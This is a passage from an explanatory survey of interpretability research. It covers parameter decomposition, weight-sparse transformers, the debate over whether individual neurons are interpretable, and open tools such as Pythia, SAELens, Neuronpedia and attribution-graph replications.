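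VPD also met its third requirement only in part. The team measured how far adversarial removals could shift the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals and 40.2 after 320 steps. The team argues that complete resistance is an unreasonable requirement, because circuits that a model isn't using still produce a little interference. This interference normally cancels out, but an adversary can keep only the part that pushes in one direction, as in the example of the 100 parts. The team does not know how much resistance is enough, but expects that substantially more is possible.

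Circuits that a model uses almost all the time may be especially hard for VPD to separate, because the method relies on some parts being unneeded on some inputs. A participant in the discussion of *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* did not know whether VPD could distinguish such circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues' whole approach assumes that a network consists of distinct mechanisms and does not use all of them on every input. They acknowledge in a footnote that one must accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The small number of parts needed per token supports this assumption, but the differences between training runs count against the idea that each network has one true set of mechanisms. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that AI models may not reduce to mechanisms a person can follow, a decomposition could meet all four requirements and still not be understandable.

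### Training a readable model instead

OpenAI took the opposite approach in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to be easier to read from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one parameter in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

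The models learned to write Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, meaning neurons or single channels that carry information, and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A researcher can follow every step of this circuit, but nobody has traced VPD's 150 parts in the same way.

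Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is much stronger evidence for their explanation of the circuit than a good score on the original task.

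The tests of the circuits are otherwise less demanding than VPD's. The main test sets everything outside the circuit to its average value at once, and the six-part explanation of "her" passed a similar test. But Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance.

Weight-sparse models are easier to read, but they are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with added layers that translate between the two, but their results are preliminary. VPD, by contrast, can be applied to a model that has already been trained, without making it less capable.

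Other researchers have built on the sparse models and circuits that OpenAI released. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining parameters in such models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. It proposes using sparse models to develop tools until researchers find a similarly readable way to divide up the parameters of ordinary models. The Goodfire team is trying to find one.

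## Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic on whether single neurons can be read

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all replace a model's neurons with units that researchers hope to understand more easily. When Anthropic introduced its SAEs in 2023, it explained that neurons are a poor unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic. Its first example was a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

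This became the standard view, but researchers at Transluce and Goodfire have since argued that most neurons in modern language models are understandable after all. A November 2026 study from Anthropic itself supports much of their case.

### Why a neuron can have two jobs

In many recent language models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of two sums:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

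Here x is the list of numbers for the current token, and g and u are fixed lists of parameters. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. The neuron then adds a × w to the model's running list for that token, where w is another fixed list. For example:

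| Gate, g · x | Second sum, u · x | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 × w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7 × w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | Almost nothing |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | Almost nothing |

When the gate is open, the neuron can either add w or subtract it, possibly in quite different situations. These are the neuron's two poles. Even if each pole has one clear function, a researcher who looks at both together will see a mixture.

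### Transluce's descriptions

In October 2024, Transluce published descriptions of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, describing positive and negative activations separately. It adapted the OpenAI method that Cunningham and colleagues had used on SAE features, but generated several descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that scored best. It trained small open models to write and score the descriptions, which made covering a whole model affordable.

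Monitor, the Transluce interface from the "berry" example, shows which of these descriptions apply while the model answers a question. In Transluce's own demonstration, the model wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Monitor showed that neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, were active. Suppressing these neurons corrected the answer, but as with the rupee neurons, this doesn't prove what caused the error.

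Transluce then used neurons to trace circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to a singular or plural subject. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as identifying the city's state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

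This weakens the practical case for SAEs, which take a lot of compute to train and lose information that the neurons keep. It does not show that each neuron has only one function, because the neurons in a small circuit can have other functions elsewhere. Stanford shares credit for the work, since Arora and Wu were there as well as at Transluce. Arora and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

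### Cammarata changes sides

Nick Cammarata helped establish the view that neurons are hard to read. At OpenAI, Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and, with Chris Olah, found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. By October 2026, Cammarata was at Goodfire and had concluded that the evidence had been misread. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, the resulting essay drew wide attention, including from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

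Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* begins with Inception v1. In the original circuit, a car feature appeared to be spread across a set of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah had assumed that later neurons could recover the car from that combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata blames poor tools and an old architecture that made the later layers learn badly. In a model with the same size and training data but newer architectural improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

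Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should start to represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron. Instead, the small networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into specific kinds. This is probably the essay's best evidence, because the two accounts predict different results. But it comes from image models, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how often concepts occur together.

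For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B:

| Share of poles | Judgment |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Counting neurons instead of poles gives a lower figure. If 90 percent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Even so, the 2023 results were much lower. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

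### What counts as one job?

Some of the difference comes from better tools. One neuron in the Qwen audit responds to the *Titanic*, but it also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of those cases, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it used only the text before each token.

Some of the difference comes from definitions. Cammarata concedes that the share of neurons with a single job depends on how many weak activations one counts and how broadly one defines a job. The *Titanic* neuron also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines, which Cammarata treats as offshoots of the same job. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when strongly active, but the samples were small. Cammarata warns against taking the overall figure as precise, and included it mainly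 because early readers wanted one.

Cammarata calls most of the remaining mixtures recursive generalization, in which the set of patterns a neuron detects grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

The example is convincing, but with enough steps a person can connect almost any two concepts. Cats and cars might seem unrelated until someone notices the V shape, and someone determined to link "rain" and "money" could probably do so too. Relatedness therefore needs a test in which the judge does not already know that the two concepts share a neuron.

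### Goodfire's measurements

Four weeks after the essay, Cammarata and four Goodfire colleagues published more systematic results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token.

They first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass through the model, which raised its loss by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3 percent and bottom 3 percent of its activations. If weak activations matter little, researchers can largely ignore them, along with much of the apparent mixture in what a neuron responds to.

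A rise of 2.9 percent is not trivial, however. When Goodfire decomposed its own small language model, a rise of 4.8 percent made the model perform like one given 27 percent of the training. The two models are too different for an exact comparison, but the weak activations evidently contribute something to performance.

Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. They grouped these connections into modes, each representing one way the neuron is used. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for "tornado", perhaps because the words end alike. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title.

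AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

| Task for a model that has only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, then use the predictions in place of the real values | Repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be repaired |
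| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The second test is the most informative, because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The first test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the description is wrong for 5 percent of the passages where the neuron is active and 5 percent of those where it is not. In ordinary text, the description would flag more than 50 passages wrongly for every one it flagged correctly. Random text also contains few near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

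### Anthropic looks at the output

Transluce's descriptions cover what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what the neuron adds to the model's output. Both researchers were at Anthropic, Shone through its fellows program. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret each neuron's w, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

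One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it makes the word "John" more likely in each case. Its output therefore has one meaning, although its inputs make it look polysemantic. Transluce's description of the neuron does not mention John.

The toy network for cats, rain and money shows what superposition would look like from the output side. When a sentence mentions only rain, the two neurons make these contributions:

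| | Cats | Rain | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Total | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Neuron 1 promotes rain and money equally, and the network gets the right answer only because neuron 2 cancels the push toward money. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that, like neuron 1, contribute two unrelated concepts at once, and found such behavior in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

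They also addressed two other objections to studying neurons. One was that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They agreed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

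Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. Cammarata asked how many jobs a pole has across all the texts that activate it, while they asked how often a neuron does two unrelated things at the same moment. The John neuron easily passes the second test, but whether it passes the first depends on whether "adds John" counts as one job. It probably should if the goal is to predict the model's next word, but an auditor using the neuron to detect when a model's computation involves password cracking would get false alarms on New Testament text.

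Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAE probes had similarly done worse than simple trained probes. But neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Since the neurons are already in the model, none of this required training an SAE or collecting labels.

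### The skeptics

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

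Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the work is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Given the results from Tigges and colleagues and from Anthropic, "hunch" is now too harsh a word. Those results are a weaker answer to Hilton, because knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them work together. Nanda's judgment also looks reasonable so far, because trained classifiers are still usually better detectors.

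Goodfire's sparsity result may depend on its choice of model. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8 percent of the neurons in the groups their model selected, and left untouched another group that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token if their loss could rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 percent, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. A full explanation of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, though these counts don't show whether each neuron has one job.

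Another worry is that a description based on ordinary text may be accurate for that text but miss the rare input that matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate bad behavior in unfamiliar situations. It is also unclear whether the results apply to the labs' own models, whose architectures are secret. Anthropic could check this on Claude, but the examples in its study come from open models.

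### Superposition somewhere else

Neurons could be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a list of only 4,096 numbers, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

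Linsefors also points out that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer working parts than neurons in the blocks of neurons. If those blocks stored many extra features, one would expect more parts than neurons. This evidence comes from one small model, and the decomposition varies between training runs.

The proposal fits the evidence well. The two neurons in the toy network only store a compressed list and have no gate or ReLU of their own, so they resemble the residual stream more than a block of neurons in a language model. Elhage and colleagues' results could therefore hold for the residual stream while Cammarata is right about the neurons. SAEs trained on the residual stream, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, would still be useful.

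### An experiment that could decide

The essay suggests that a better test is to examine why particular concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, a network could combine concepts in many almost equally good ways, so which ones share a neuron is largely a matter of chance, whereas under recursive generalization they share a neuron because one developed from the other. Counting neurons that have a single function will not settle the argument, because the two sides can disagree about what counts as one function.

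Researchers could train the same language model several times from different random starts and collect the neurons that serve more than one function. The same combinations of functions should keep appearing if Cammarata is right, but should mostly change from run to run if they are arbitrary.

Recurrence alone would not be enough, because superposition could also produce it. Concepts that rarely occur together interfere less, so a network might repeatedly combine the same two unrelated concepts. Judges would need to rate how related the concepts in each pair are, without knowing which pairs came from neurons and which were chosen for comparison. The concepts in the comparison pairs should occur together just as rarely. If Cammarata is right, the concepts in the pairs from neurons should seem much more closely related.

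The experiment should also include untrained networks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of random networks, so they recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. If judges found pairs from untrained networks as closely related as pairs from trained ones, their ratings would not be evidence for recursive generalization.

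Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with predictions from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage. To learn how much combinations of neurons matter, researchers could do the same for every neuron in a layer at once, and then for several layers. If the model still worked, the individual descriptions would contain most of the information it needs. If it failed, researchers would still have to find out whether the descriptions were too imprecise or whether the neurons together carry information that no description of a single neuron can capture.

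## EleutherAI and Decode Research: open models, shared tools and a joint replication

In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models for studying how models learn. Cunningham's team, the Bristol group and the researchers who extracted 75 copying circuits all experimented on these models. Decode Research provides a library for SAEs and the website Neuronpedia. In 2025 both organizations joined Goodfire, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test a circuit-tracing method that Anthropic had invented.

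### Models with their training history

It is hard to tell from a finished model when it learned something or from which text. EleutherAI and its collaborators therefore trained the models in *Pythia* (2023) with the same design, on the same text in the same order. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, according to *Hidden Holes* (2024). The text was the Pile, a public dataset EleutherAI had assembled earlier. EleutherAI also released checkpoints, copies of each model saved at many points during training.

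With these records, researchers can study how memorization develops during training. If a model can recite a passage from its training text, a researcher can look up when the model trained on it, because the order of the text is fixed. The researcher can then load the checkpoints from just before and just after that point and prompt each one to complete the passage. If only the later checkpoint succeeds, training on the passage at that point probably caused the model to memorize it. Repeating the test on a larger Pythia model, which trained on the same passage at the same point, shows the effect of size.

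*Pythia* includes three case studies, on memorization, gender bias, and how a model's performance depends on how often terms appear in its training text. Staff at a frontier lab can do such studies on their own models, but outsiders rarely get both a model's checkpoints and its training text.

Stability AI, a company known for image generators, supplied EleutherAI with the computing power for training, and CoreWeave supplied some for evaluation. Even the largest Pythia model is small by commercial standards, so the models are of little use for studying abilities that only much stronger models have.

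EleutherAI also publishes its code for training SAEs and scoring descriptions of features, which the Bristol group adapted.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Decode's library, SAELens, lets researchers train SAEs and use those that others have trained. Its main developer is David Chanin, who led the work on feature absorption. In April 2026 he added SynthSAEBench, a set of about 16,000 artificial features that lets anyone check an SAE's output against known features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) gives results for five SAE designs. Conjecture had tested its SAEs on known features in 2022, but it used its own data. A shared set lets different groups compare their results directly.

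For its first months, Neuronpedia was a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. According to Lin, who created the site, about half of the more than 10,000 explanations they submitted scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, with guidance from the researcher Joseph Bloom, Lin dropped the game and began building tools for researchers.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can now look up a feature and see the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. They can search more than 50 million features, either by description or by which ones respond to their own text. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature and watch the model's answer change. All of this works in a browser, "with no setup and no GPU", according to the site's *Introduction*.

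Hosting matters most for large models. In January 2025, Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models, one of which has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Anyone could download its SAE, but few people could run the model itself. In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that its site would run both the model and the SAE, "by popular demand".

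Decode has also improved Neuronpedia's descriptions of features. The older method asked a language model what the most strongly activating tokens had in common. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a feature that this method described as "citation numbers". The token after the most active one was always "8", so the feature was predicting an 8. Decode's new method also shows the language model the tokens that come next and the tokens the feature promotes, and it described the same feature as "say 8". Lin supported the method with examples instead of a systematic comparison, and expected it to do worse on patterns that extend over long passages.

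On March 31, 2025, Decode made the site's code and data public, after pausing most work on new site features for two months to prepare. The data totaled more than four terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and 50 million explanations. People can now run a private copy of the site with their own models or add to the public one.

Usage figures for the site are patchy. In June 2025, users' programs sent it a record 100,000 requests in one day. Users had made almost 5,000 attribution graphs by then and just over 7,000 by early August, so the first rush had slowed. One script can send thousands of requests, and people probably made many of the graphs out of curiosity, so these figures have the same weakness as EleutherAI's download counts.

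### The releases of 2026

Most of the methods that Neuronpedia added in 2026 came from elsewhere. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, and its home page list these main additions:

| Month | Addition | Who developed it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Assistant Axis, which tracks how far a model drifts from its usual persona | Anthropic and its fellows |
| January | Gemma Scope 2, SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models | Google DeepMind |
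| April | Circuit tracing that covers attention | OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University |
| April | A viewer for the weight-sparse model | OpenAI, with Decode |
| May | Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text | Anthropic |
| June | HeadVis, a browser for attention heads | Anthropic |
| July | The Jacobian lens, or J-lens | Anthropic |
| August | interp-engine, software for running models and reading their activations | Decode |
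| November | Data on 8.6 million neurons, with 1.3 million explanations | Decode and volunteers |

Adding another group's method to Neuronpedia can take a lot of work. OpenAI's weight-sparse model was trained only on Python code, and Neuronpedia's usual tools gave its neurons vague descriptions such as "snippets of code". Decode wrote a new tool for describing Python and rewrote an existing dataset to remove words absent from the model's training data. Decode also displayed positive and negative activations separately, as Transluce had done for Llama. One neuron, for example, was strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted".

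Decode also applies interpretability methods to models that the methods' inventors did not cover. By June, it offered pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). In July, Neuronpedia had J-lenses for 36 models and asked users to contribute more.

### From Dallas to Austin

Decode's first joint project with Anthropic was about attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influenced other features and the model's output on one prompt. Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 in ten studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current commercial model. In August, 18 researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported how well the method worked outside Anthropic.

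In their report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the example of a prompt to Gemma-2-2B: "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The right answer is Austin. The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might simply have learned that Dallas and Austin go together. The answer alone can't distinguish these possibilities. A graph can, and making one takes five steps:

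1. Run the prompt with transcoders in place of the blocks of neurons, so that a limited number of active features replaces thousands of neurons.
2. Add an "error node" wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real output. The error node supplies the difference, so the model's answer does not change.
3. Calculate how much each input token, feature and error node contributed directly to each later feature and to the answer.
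4. Prune the graph by deleting whatever had little influence on the answer.
5. Group features with similar meanings, such as several for Texas, and give each group a name.

Suppose that the result, with invented numbers, is:

| Group of features | Sources of its input |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | 80% from the word "Dallas", 20% from error nodes |
| "Capital" | 100% from the word "capital" |
| "Say Austin" | 50% from "Texas", 20% from "capital", 20% directly from the word "Dallas", 10% from error nodes |

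The word "Dallas" accounts for 60 percent of the influence on "say Austin": 20 percent directly and 40 percent through "Texas" (80 percent of the 50 percent that passes through "Texas"). The word "capital" accounts for another 20 percent. Error nodes account for the remaining 20 percent, half directly and half through "Texas". Words in the prompt therefore account for 80 percent of the influence, a share researchers call the replacement score.

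Errors build up along a chain. If every group gets 10 percent of its input from error nodes, the graph accounts for 90 percent of the input after one step but only 59 percent after five.

In the real graph, Gemma activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, so both guesses about the model were partly right.

A graph is only a hypothesis until someone changes the features and checks the effect. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, did this with a similar prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is":

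| Change | New answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" features | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" features | Albany |
| Add a feature for California | Sacramento |

When Lin suppressed the "capital" features, the model named the state, and when he suppressed the "Texas" features, it named New York's capital. The California test is the most convincing because the graph predicted one particular answer out of many, and the model gave it. Lin considered the two suppression tests pretty strong evidence but not proof. They also don't show how much the shortcuts matter. Lin pushed the features downward, which may do more than remove their normal contribution.

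### What the replications found

Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built Circuit Tracer, an open library for making the graphs. Anthropic credits Decode as a collaborator on the project. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire wrote a version for its own use.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs mostly made sense, although some parts were impossible to interpret and others were missing. The mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the open models were much smaller.

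"Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", depending on whether "the file" is the object of "changed" or the subject of a new clause. A small Llama model has features that mark the ends of clauses and the subjects of sentences. Changing these features changed how the model continued the text.

The result for rhymes was less certain. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for "-ent" itself. The teams could not tell whether the models really combine several rough rules like these or the transcoder had split one rule into pieces.

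Goodfire chose a task that other researchers had already explained. In 2023, Hanna and two colleagues, including Alexandre Variengien, who also worked on Redwood's circuit study, examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a correct completion is a number above 11. They found neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote those above it, for a wide range of starting years.

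Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a transcoder with 589,824 features also found parts of the model that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But many of its features were much narrower than the neurons. One affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Another feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

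The strangest feature promoted even numbers when the starting year was odd, which doesn't help with choosing a later year. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggested that the feature represents opposites in general, but they had picked it by hand from a longer list because it looked interesting.

At least two things could explain the differences from the 2023 study. Transcoders, like SAEs, are trained to use few features at a time, which favors narrow features. Goodfire also selected its features using a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues had combined many. Goodfire thought more prompts might produce a cleaner circuit.

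These replications were not fully independent of Anthropic. Its staff had spent significant time helping the other groups implement the method, and some of the method's inventors co-wrote the joint report. Anthropic had also invested in Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The best evidence of their independence is the separately written software, since a mistake in Anthropic's code would not have carried over to it automatically. But nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model's activations are private.

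### Cross-layer or per-layer?

The joint study also tested how best to build the substitute for the neurons. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block of neurons. Anthropic had used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature is computed from the input to one block but can contribute to the output of that block and every later one. A single cross-layer feature can therefore represent a concept that the model carries through several layers, whereas per-layer transcoders would need a separate copy in each layer.

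This makes cross-layer transcoders much larger. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so per-layer transcoders need 12 decoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, the first layer's features need 12 decoders, the second layer's need 11, and so on, for a total of 78. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so it needs 26 decoders for per-layer transcoders and 351 for a cross-layer transcoder.

Four teams divided up eleven designs, which would have been a lot of work for one team. They trained transcoders for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and calculated replacement scores on 260 prompts. They gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many features to keep total parameter counts about equal. The cross-layer transcoders still performed better, but not dramatically, so per-layer transcoders remain a reasonable choice for a group with few GPUs.

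EleutherAI's skip transcoders did less well than they had in January. They reconstructed each layer's output more accurately than ordinary per-layer transcoders, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were no better. They had some advantage on a Llama model. The researchers suspected that the added linear term passes on errors from earlier layers. Gonçalo Paulo and Stepan Shabalin, two of the three people who had introduced skip transcoders, were among the researchers.

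The teams also failed with another promising idea, training a set of skip transcoders further to match GPT-2's final predictions. This narrowed the gap between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Goodfire's parameter decomposition team later found that transcoders trained on a model's final output can learn to compensate for one another's errors, which may partly explain the result.

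Researchers who want a graph with few features can train a transcoder that uses few features or prune the graph afterwards. The study found that relying entirely on either method gave a lower replacement score than combining them, for a graph of the same size. The teams recommend training a transcoder that uses about 5 to 10 times as many features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess. For a graph with 10 features per token, that means training for 50 to 100. The combination probably works better because pruning can take account of the particular prompt, while the training penalty has to suit all kinds of text.

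For researchers outside the labs, storage can be a bigger obstacle than design. In Llama 3.2 1B, each of 16 blocks of neurons receives 2,048 numbers per token and produces 2,048 more. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes about 131 kilobytes per token, or 131 terabytes for a billion tokens. EleutherAI's training library, clt-training, recomputes these numbers as needed instead of saving them. This rules out the usual shuffling of tokens from different texts, but the teams found that skipping the shuffle barely affected the final result, though it made training less stable.

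### What the graphs leave out

A transcoder can give the right outputs and still misrepresent how the model computes them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, much as adding five hours on a clock turns the hand by the same amount wherever it starts. Attribution graphs of addition show many separate features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a memorized table, rather than this general rule.

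Lindsey and colleagues describe this as shattering the geometry of the model. A transcoder is trained to preserve information, but not the shape in which the model stores it. This fault is more serious than an occasional missing feature, because a researcher who saw only the graph could conclude that the model had memorized its sums.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. A graph of how a model adds 57 and 39 doesn't directly show how it adds any other two numbers, and a graph of how it gets from Dallas to Austin doesn't show how it stores facts in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging the graphs of many related prompts, but someone still has to choose the prompts, and the merged graph will miss any mechanism that appears in none of them.

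In many cases, error nodes supplied so much of the influence in a graph that researchers could not follow the important paths. The graphs are also more useful for explaining what a model did than why it did not do something else, such as refuse a harmful request.

The original method also doesn't explain why an attention head attended to a given word. It shows only that the head carried information from that word to another. OpenMOSS later extended the graphs to cover why heads attend where they do, and since April 2026 visitors to Neuronpedia have been able to make these graphs for a small Qwen model.

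### Releases from labs and universities

Labs can make much larger open releases than Decode can. Chanin's team found feature absorption in SAEs from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, which also provided the transcoders for the first version of Circuit Tracer. Gemma Scope 2 has more than 64 million features for ten Gemma 3 models, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The 14 SAEs that Decode presented as new in June 2026 have about one million features in total, and other researchers had trained several of them.

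But each lab decides which models to open up. Gemma Scope covers only Google's own open models. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software but not Claude's transcoders or activations. Visitors to Neuronpedia can view Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they have to use another company's model to make their own. The new SAEs that Decode presented cover models from Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, a wider range of developers than a lab's release usually covers.

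The main university counterpart is NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations. It was developed by the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project connected with David Bau of Northeastern University. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was using NNsight to run several of its models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Circuit Tracer, which had previously worked with only a few selected models, had also adopted NNsight by then. This let users trace almost any openly available language model after writing a short description of the model's parts.

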